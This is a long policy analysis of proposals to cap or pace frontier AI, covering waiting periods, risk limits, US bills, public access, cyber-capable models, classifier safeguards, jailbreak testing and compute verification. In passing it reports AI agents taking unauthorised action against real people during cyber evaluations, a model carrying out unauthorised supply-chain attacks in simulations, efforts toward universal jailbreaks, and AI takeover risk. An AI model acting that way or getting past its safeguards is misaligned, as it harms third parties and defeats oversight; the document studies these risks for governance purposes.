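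Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumption that companies can make the risks very small by working carefully. Amodei hopes Anthropic can lead the industry and get other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks this strategy also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate.

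Political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether a leading AI company should design the rules at all. He argued that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He also doubted that outside evaluators could stay independent if the company paid them or might later hire them. The November essay's call for binding rules from Congress partly addresses this criticism, but Anthropic would still have helped to write them.

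OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer to a legal ceiling. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might lose control of something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their values. They would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Unlike a waiting period, which controls how quickly AI advances, this proposal would limit how capable it can become. It doesn't say that the public should get AI at the limit.

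### How much time the rules would buy

The August text gives no numerical results for its options, but several later posts use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much similar rules would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay before AI can fully automate AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay before superintelligence.

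| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
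| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods gain little time because researchers can continue with a model that is only slightly worse. At an improvement rate of 16 points a year, a model 60 days behind scores less than 3 points lower. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

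The six-week delay slows AI even less in the model because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American competitors are often only a few months apart, but this describes how far it sets the company back against competitors rather than how much it slows AI. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

All these figures are uncertain medians or rough estimates. The waiting-period figures come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

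The AI Futures Project estimated that if the US halted, China would take about a year to catch up. China is only 4 to 8 months behind, but it learns much from American models and methods, so it would advance more slowly without new ones. Domestic rules might therefore last about a year before the government had to relax them to stay ahead. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime.

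Fixed compute quotas slow AI development, but most of the extra time this gives society comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI could help with safety research. The nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the quotas at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

### A limit on risk

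The project's fourth option would cap the risk from each company's operations. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would forbid the company to exceed a limit such as 1% a month.

That figure comes from an example in which, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In the example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%, and regulation could cut it to about 40% without letting China overtake the US. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one takeover after 17 months would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%.

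The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% chance of catastrophe per month is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the project thinks even the 1% limit might be extremely hard to meet during rapid progress. Unlike a compute quota, the limit would at least reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model.

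A risk limit could widen or narrow public access. If assessors worried most about AI escaping control during automated research, a company might reduce its internal use and sell more to customers. The company might instead keep the model for its own staff if assessors worried most about criminals misusing it.

In August, the project called a risk limit its best guess at the ideal system, but warned that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. By November, writers on the project's blog had turned against a closely related approach, in which a company must present a safety case arguing that its model will not cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if auditors are not convinced.

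In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model that could be dangerous. Under pressure to continue, auditors might approve dangerous models anyway. Waiting for a failed safety case could also mean slowing down too late. Amodei's proposed law includes a similar rule, which would block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research.

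### The bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills or drafts on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

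The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally or externally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable or how many resources it puts into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the rules would take 18 months to come into force, which is longer than the delay from any of the modelled measures.

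Anthropic circulated a much weaker draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also included some useful rules on company security and automated AI research. The draft gives some support to Karpf's suspicion that Anthropic favours regulation that suits it, although the November essay calls for stronger government powers.

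| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would test models | Stronger state laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Models that the government judges dangerous | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Independent verification organisations | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models that fail safety standards, and possibly the growth of capabilities or inputs | Government evaluators inside companies | Stay in force |
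| Anthropic's leaked draft | Models that a federal court agrees to block | Outside evaluators, who could certify themselves | Mostly overridden |

When American politicians say that an AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", they usually mean that states should be free to pass stricter laws. Sara Jacobs uses the phrase in this sense for the SAFE AI Act in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Amodei uses it in the same sense in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

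The phrase is a response to earlier attempts to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in June. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have overridden several state laws, and the company promised to revise that part after criticism. In this debate, a "floor" is a minimum strength of regulation, so someone can support one without wanting to give anybody access to AI.

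None of the four proposals guarantees public access. MONITOR could leave the public with weaker AI by blocking a model's release while the company kept using it. SAFE would also test models before internal use, and CAISI could use its power over growth to slow a company's best models. Even then, the company could sell a weaker model, charge more than most people can pay, or sell nothing to the public.

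A law that tied private capability to public access would need an additional licence condition. For example, a company could use a model internally for testing and safety work, but could use it for anything else only if it also sold the public a model at least as capable. The state would still have to pay for people who could not afford the public model. If a model was too dangerous to sell, the company would have to limit it to testing and safety work, even if other research with it might have made it safer.

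## How high the shared limit can be, and who is exempt

If the public advisor is as capable as the law allows private AI to be, everyone gets that level of capability, including people who want to rob a bank or make a poison. The law therefore has to set the limit at a level that society can tolerate in their hands. Governments could probably trust vetted hospitals, laboratories and network defenders with more capable models that would be too dangerous to sell to everyone.

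Let U be the highest capability that is safe for everyone to use and V the highest that is safe for vetted users, with V above U. If the government sets the shared limit at U, vetted users can't do anything that requires capability between U and V. If it sets the limit at V, more people will misuse AI. It can also keep the public at U and exempt vetted users, but that reopens a capability gap of V − U between the two groups. Better safeguards would raise U and reduce the drawbacks of all three options.

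### What defenders lose and attackers gain

Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave the model to selected network defenders and companies that maintain critical software rather than releasing it generally. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

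A strict cap at the public level would have denied those defenders their head start, and AI can find many flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. It isn't clear how many of those fixes needed a restricted model.

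Defenders would lose less in the daily work of protecting a network, because they can't yet automate much of it. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by the NCSC's Dave Chismon that an attacker's AI agent can check whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step.

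The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests what attackers would gain from a higher public level. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and told them to attack a simulated company network it had built with strong security controls and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

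Real networks may be harder to break into, since nobody was defending this one and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. If the public floor were an Astra model without safeguards, anyone with a few hundred dollars could try such attacks.

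Criminals already use weaker AI. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. A higher public level could endanger well-maintained networks as well as neglected ones.

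The choice of test would greatly affect U. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A law that kept any model that completed this test from the public would have set the limit below Mythos Preview, while a law that used the December test would have allowed GPT-5.6 Sol.

A government also can't easily limit a model's hacking ability without limiting its other abilities. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A limit low enough to make an unprotected model harmless to networks would probably also make it a worse legal or medical advisor.

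The best argument for exempting defenders is that most of the benefit goes to other people. When a browser's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. By contrast, a property company that uses a better model in its eviction cases gains at its tenants' expense.

### The same model with fewer safeguards

The Fable and Mythos versions of a model differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. More than 95% of sessions triggered no classifier, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

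An exemption from safeguards creates a much smaller gap between users than access to a stronger model does. A tenant with Fable and a landlord with Mythos would get equally good advice about a lease, but a landlord with a stronger model would get better advice about almost everything. A law could therefore require everyone to use the same weights and lift safeguards for vetted users only in their own fields. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists Fable without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. OpenAI planned a similar restriction on Astra's cyber abilities (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

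These safeguards have drawbacks for the public. At launch, Fable passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, and a filter that broad in a universal advisor might also catch patients' questions about their medicines. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it detect misuse. A state that did the same would hold a month of its residents' legal and medical questions.

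Safeguards can also fail. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the classifiers. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone can use them widely.

Classifiers work only while the provider runs the model, because people who download the weights can leave the classifiers out. A public advisor that depends on classifiers therefore can't have open weights. Developers could instead remove dangerous material from the training data. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

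Konwinski objects to restricted access because it creates a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI but can hardly access the best systems. A public licensing body with published criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer this objection, though researchers would still need permission.

In biology, U may already be below the capability of models on sale. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports AISI's finding that the best models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. Anthropic also uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one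 for help with new ones. Its September system card treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. A universal advisor with similar abilities would therefore need strong biology safeguards, and researchers would need exemptions from them. Mythos-class models have beaten specialised protein models at a step in gene-therapy design, but Anthropic warns that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

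### Four likely exemptions

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably demand models above the limit, and secrecy would make their use hard to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. A law could restrict exempt models to named tasks like this one and give security-cleared inspectors access to the logs. It could also bar police, prosecutors and tax officials from using the models against residents, and bar contractors from using them for private clients.

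Safety researchers need stronger models to discover dangers before the public encounters them. In one of AISI's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Company safety teams, government institutes and perhaps universities would hold the stronger models. The law could require them to work on monitored computers and ban them from using the models for products or paying clients. Konwinski wants many more researchers to study these risks, but each additional team with the weights is another team someone could steal them from.

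Testing needs an exemption because the next public model has to exist before anyone can approve it. If capability rises 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a 30-day test creates a gap of only 1.3 points between the model being tested and the public one. The developer and the examiners would have the better model during that time, but the law could forbid them to use it for other work. It could also set a deadline by which the developer must release the model, weaken it or delete it.

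Even a short test can be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Examiners would therefore need sealed networks. They would also need published rules. The US government set up voluntary reviews of advanced models in 2026, but Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, so some companies might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

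An exemption for narrow scientific systems, such as models that predict the shape of proteins, would mainly help universities and drug companies and have little effect on who wins an eviction case. But a system that trades shares or predicts how a judge will rule is also narrow, and exempting it would bring back unequal access in areas where a better model most harms its user's rivals. The law would have to list permitted purposes and require tests of whether each system could do anything else. Some narrow biological tools may also be too dangerous for general use.

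This exemption would not restore everything that scientists lose under a cap. In the June tests, Mythos 5 worked largely on its own for over a week and trained a specialised model that outperformed one 100 times larger, recently published in *Science*. Scientists limited to a weaker general model might never develop such a tool.

All four exemptions would be easier to control if they applied to tasks instead of whole organisations. A hospital could then use a stronger model to look for new treatments but would have to use the public one to defend itself against a patient's lawsuit.

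### Whether equal models give equal advice

Users of the same model can already buy different amounts of inference. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference, and concluded that the time when all users had similar AI was over.

Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. Ignoring the cost of input, a tenant with $20 can buy 500,000 tokens, while a property company with $20,000 can buy 500 million, a thousand times as many. If each tenfold increase in inference compute still helped as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute, the company's advantage would be like using a model trained with 27 to 1,000 times as much compute.

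The real advantage in an eviction case is probably smaller, because no program can check whether a legal argument will persuade a judge. But Ord also expects extra inference to help with work that takes people a long time, which includes searching through old cases.

Money can also buy speed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers who pay double can get output up to 2.5 times as fast. The extra speed hardly matters to someone with a month to answer an eviction notice, but it could matter a great deal to a share trader.

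The property company can also give the model its private records of a thousand earlier evictions, including which arguments worked and how much tenants accepted to settle. Its lawyers know which facts to mention and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. Courts could publish more of their records, and legal-aid lawyers could help tenants question the advisor, but neither would make the two sides equal.

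### Whether to limit inference per user

A ceiling on models may need a limit on inference for safety reasons alone. When AISI let AI agents use more compute in its tests, their measured capability changed. A model that looks safe when each test costs $10 may be dangerous to offer to someone who can spend $10,000. Ord notes that a person seeking help with a weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, so they could spend heavily on each. U therefore depends on both the model and the user's budget. Regulators should either test models with the most inference compute that anyone can buy or limit users to the amount tested.

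Individual limits would be easy to get around. Suppose each person could use $20 of inference a month. Nine people's allowances would cover the $168 cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's December test, and three would cover the $50 run. A company with 10,000 employees could lawfully pool $200,000 a month. The limit would also stop defenders from searching large programs for flaws unless they had another exemption. It would not affect people who ran open models on their own chips.

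For ordinary advice, a larger public allowance would probably do more for equality than a limit on everyone. If an ordinary answer costs one cent and extra inference stops helping after a thousandfold increase, the best answer the model can give costs $10. The state could pay for several such answers for every tenant facing eviction, and the property company would gain little by spending more. A larger allowance would not work in share trading or hacking, where each further attempt may find something new. Even with a cap on model capability, whoever could afford the most attempts would have a large advantage.

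## Verifying that nobody trains above the cap

Under a cap with exemptions, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is training a model above the limit, and whether those allowed to hold a stronger model use it only for permitted work. The first job mainly involves finding AI chips and checking what they compute. The second requires seeing how a company's staff use its models.

Most verification designs start with chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips built for AI also greatly outperform other hardware, so a large developer can't easily do without them.

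Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. A government that only wants to check its own companies has an easier task because it can order them to open their records and buildings.

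### From the factory to the data centre

Production records are the easiest place to begin. The UN (2025) notes in a brief on verifying frontier AI that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors at its factories could count the finished chips and compare the total with what buyers have registered. This would need little new technology, but it would miss any chips a factory hides and wouldn't show where the millions of chips already sold are now.

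Governments can track chips after sale by keeping a register of owners. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends rules that would require factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Governments could set up such a register quickly, but it would miss chips that changed hands illegally.

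Many chips could be lost to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite US export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Chips could report their rough location by signing messages with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

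Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police search for chips already in circulation and move them to monitored sites. The searchers would combine sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity use, tips from insiders and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to see a suspicious site. Each method can help find chips that others miss. Sales records may not show where a chip went after a resale, for example, while electricity use can expose a large site but not a small one. Bringing the chips together would leave inspectors with fewer places to watch. Agencies could start the search with existing methods, though a full search would take a lot of work and cooperation.

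The largest data centres are hard to hide because each can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Satellites can show a rival government where the centres are and roughly how fast they are growing. Inspectors who get inside can count the chips and compare the total with the register. Both methods work today if the owners or their governments cooperate, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues say states can't reliably learn from outside what each other's chips are computing.

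### Checking what the chips compute

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors monitoring registered chips would first establish whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Suppose a site declares that its chips only answer users' questions with an approved model. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, can record the requests and answers. Inspectors then pick some answers at random and rerun the approved model on the same requests. If the new answers match the old ones, apart from small numerical differences, the site probably produced the old ones as declared.

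Matching answers don't prove that the chips did nothing else, because a site might use part of its capacity to answer users and the rest to train a model. According to the post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, at least one of three conditions is necessary for confidence that inference checks would slow training substantially.

One check against hidden training is proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computation. Another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would keep erasing a half-trained model. The last is to recompute enough answers to ensure that less than 0.01% of outgoing traffic could carry hidden data, since machines training a model together have to exchange a lot of information. The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

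Engineers are building parts of a verification system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's checks, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This work is useful, but the tests are far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

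Such checks could eventually support a cap on capability as well as one on training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring developers to get every AI system onto an approved list before deploying it, even internally. Systems might have to pass a standard set of tests to be listed. If the list excluded models above the cap, inspectors could use recomputation to check that a company selling a weaker model was not using one of these itself.

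Recomputation also creates a secrecy problem, because whoever reruns the model needs its weights and the users' requests. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a data centre, inspected by both sides, that can run the comparison without revealing private data to either. Each monitored site would also need special-purpose verification hardware. Much of the verification that might be possible in five years is not possible today because the data centre and hardware still have to be developed and installed.

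### Plan A's monitored sites

The AI Futures Project published a much more detailed design in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a year-by-year story of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan tries to let each detect cheating without relying on the other's word.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and other evidence. The plan's authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where auditors from the other country can check the monitoring equipment.

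Both countries begin by pausing all new training. They retrofit data centres with equipment that shows whether the chips are only running finished models, so the public can keep using AI during the pause. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox list these inference-only retrofit kits among the things hardware engineers should start building.

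People disagree about how soon the equipment could be ready. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the project's own assessment lists core work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. The five years that Harack and colleagues allow seem more realistic for an agreement between rivals. A government that introduced a cap in 2026 would have to start with declarations, chip counts and site visits, and add reliable workload checks later.

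When training resumes under Plan A, the countries separate it from everyday use. Inference centres run only approved models and release only verified answers. Training and experiments take place in research centres, where American and Chinese monitors log the work. The companies still own the computers, but they must publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experimental results. Model weights and some training data stay inside the centres.

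Each research centre could send out only about a megabyte of data per second. This limit alone wouldn't contain the weights for long, since someone could send out a terabyte, about the size of the top open models, in under twelve days. Monitors would also have to recognise weights disguised as other data.

This much publicity is meant mainly to improve the decisions of governments and companies, and secondly to make it harder for either to abuse its power. It would also make cheating riskier. A company might guess what a few overworked auditors will look at, but it would struggle to predict what thousands of outsiders could find in public logs. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them with competitors immediately.

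The same publications would help anyone running a secret programme. The paper very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such programmes under full publication, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure perimeter and auditors released redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. It still recommends full publication because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about secret programmes.

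Publication may also fail to remove the incentive to do research. Companies could attract scientists by letting them publish, as DeepMind and OpenAI once did, and the first company to use an idea might still profit from it. According to a reader in the AI Futures Project's announcement thread, one of the plan's authors found the point about scientists compelling and accepted that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

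Plan A comes at least as close as Patel's release rule to combining guaranteed public access to AI with a legal cap on capability. The two countries would raise the cap together, and Astral Codex Ten writes that the resulting AIs would be available to everyone in the world. Members of the public could also buy time in the research centres and study unfinished models on the same terms as the companies' own researchers. The capability gap would then almost disappear for people who could pay, and the scenario gives Americans a dividend, initially $25,000 a year, that would help them pay.

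Users would give up some privacy in return. Only models behind the frontier could run without recording conversations, and safety researchers would see some of the records from newer models. A tenant who wanted the best legal advice might therefore have to let the provider store the conversation.

### What the untracked chips could train

Tracking 98.5% of the world's chips would still leave a large number untracked. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips was roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The untracked 1.5% would be 330,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 330,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.3 × 10^20, operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours.

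| Cap on a training run | Time for 330,000 untracked chips to reach it | Untracked chips that could reach it in a year | Share of 22 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 hours | 80 | 0.0004% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 21 hours | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 days | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3 months | 80,000 | 0.4% |

These times assume that a single organisation has gathered the chips and can run them together efficiently. Chips scattered among thousands of small owners would be much less dangerous. But the stock of chips has grown since 2025, so the same percentage would now leave more of them unaccounted for.

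To rule out a secret breach of a 10^24 FLOP cap within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 80 of the 22 million chips. No proposed tracking system is anywhere near that accurate. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they could lose track of 80,000 chips, which means tracking about 99.6%. That is still higher than Plan A's estimate, but close enough that it doesn't seem hopeless.

Larger clusters are also easier to find because they use more power. Running 330,000 H100s takes roughly 400 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which few private companies could conceal. Eighty H100s need only about 100 kilowatts, which many ordinary office buildings could supply.

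Monitored chips can also be used for secret training. If workload checks accounted for 95% of the computation at every registered site, the other 5% would equal the capacity of more than a million chips, over three times as many as the untracked ones. Most of this capacity would be awkward to use secretly because it would be spread across many sites and mixed with declared work. But a single site with 100,000 chips that diverted 5% of its capacity could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. The 95% condition might therefore slow frontier training considerably but still fail to enforce a low cap.

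A run that barely exceeds 10^24 FLOP would do little harm, since dozens of existing models were trained with more. It would be worse if the cheater went much further, and one who could hide 330,000 chips would have no reason not to. In a year, those chips could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations, which is four times a cap of 10^27 FLOP but 4,000 times a cap of 10^24. Besides being harder to verify, a low cap therefore gives a successful cheater a much bigger advantage over everyone who obeys it.

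The risk of covert training is one reason Plan A lets lawful AI keep improving. Plan A considers a hypothetical secret Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half for AI research, which is about 200 times the secret programme's compute. Plan A estimates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, and that someone would very likely discover the programme by then. It describes the uncertainty as substantial and says that members of the team had different intuitions.

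A reader in the AI Futures Project's thread proposed a simpler approach: destroying much of the world's AI chips and the factories and machines that make them. The reader argued that governments are better at controlling physical objects than at judging algorithms. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret programme would become more valuable once everyone else had stopped. A secret programme with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, but in a world without other advanced AI, by 2040 it might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research.

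The reader thought there was a better than 70% chance that spies would find such a programme first, and said that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a programme lasting more than a decade would need a secret supply of new chips, so factory inspections would be very important even if inspectors never found all the old ones. But the first few years of a low cap would still be hard to verify, as would any cap low enough for a cheater to break before the chips failed.

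### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Employees may know about a hidden cluster or an unlawful model long before an inspector does. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection as one way to check companies' claims, and warns that companies' self-reports can't replace outside oversight. Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their limits on research, because counting chips may not reveal forbidden research.

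Governments could start protecting whistleblowers now, because this takes laws and safe ways to report but no new equipment. Whistleblowing works less well against a small, loyal team. It may also become less effective as AI takes over research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might talk.

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and so could look for violations without waiting for someone to come forward. Amodei's September essay called for such evaluators, and the SAFE AI Act would place government ones inside companies. Evaluators could ask for a list of every model the company had trained and test the unreleased ones. They could also check access records to see who used which model, and question anyone whose use seemed odd.

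Evaluators are especially useful for checking that companies don't misuse exemptions. Suppose a company may use a model above the cap only for safety research. Tapping the network and recomputing the model's output can confirm which model produced a legal memo, but may not reveal why the company wanted it. An evaluator can see that the legal department requested the memo two weeks before a trial, and can ask how it relates to safety research.

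But evaluators could spend years in a company's main laboratory without learning that a subsidiary abroad had its own chips. A foreign government also has little reason to trust evaluators appointed by its rival, though it might trust equipment its own engineers had examined. And evaluators may want jobs in the industry later, which was part of Karpf's objection to Amodei's proposal. A public agency could pay them, move them between companies and bar them from working for those companies for several years afterwards.

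Embedded evaluators could start work much sooner than monitoring equipment, and a handful of frontier companies would need only a modest number of them. If 80 chips were enough to break the cap, evaluators would be needed in far more places, including universities, banks and small cloud companies. Like chip tracking, embedded evaluators therefore suit a high cap better than a low one.

### Who interprets the evidence

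Even when the evidence is good, the people who judge it have interests that can bias them. If a shipment of chips goes missing, someone has to decide whether it is a clerical error or the start of a secret programme. An official may not want to upset a company that the country depends on, and a president who hopes to stay ahead of a rival may prefer to believe it was a clerical error.

Friedman argues that Plan A requires more trust than it claims. Each country would have to trust the first declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying their findings, and the bodies that settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying.

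The reader who wanted to destroy the chip factories gave an example of how enforcement might slowly fail. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics elsewhere suspect that the model has also become more intelligent, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has about 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it raises the matter, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. The reader doubted that governments could more than halve the speed of progress by regulating algorithms this way.

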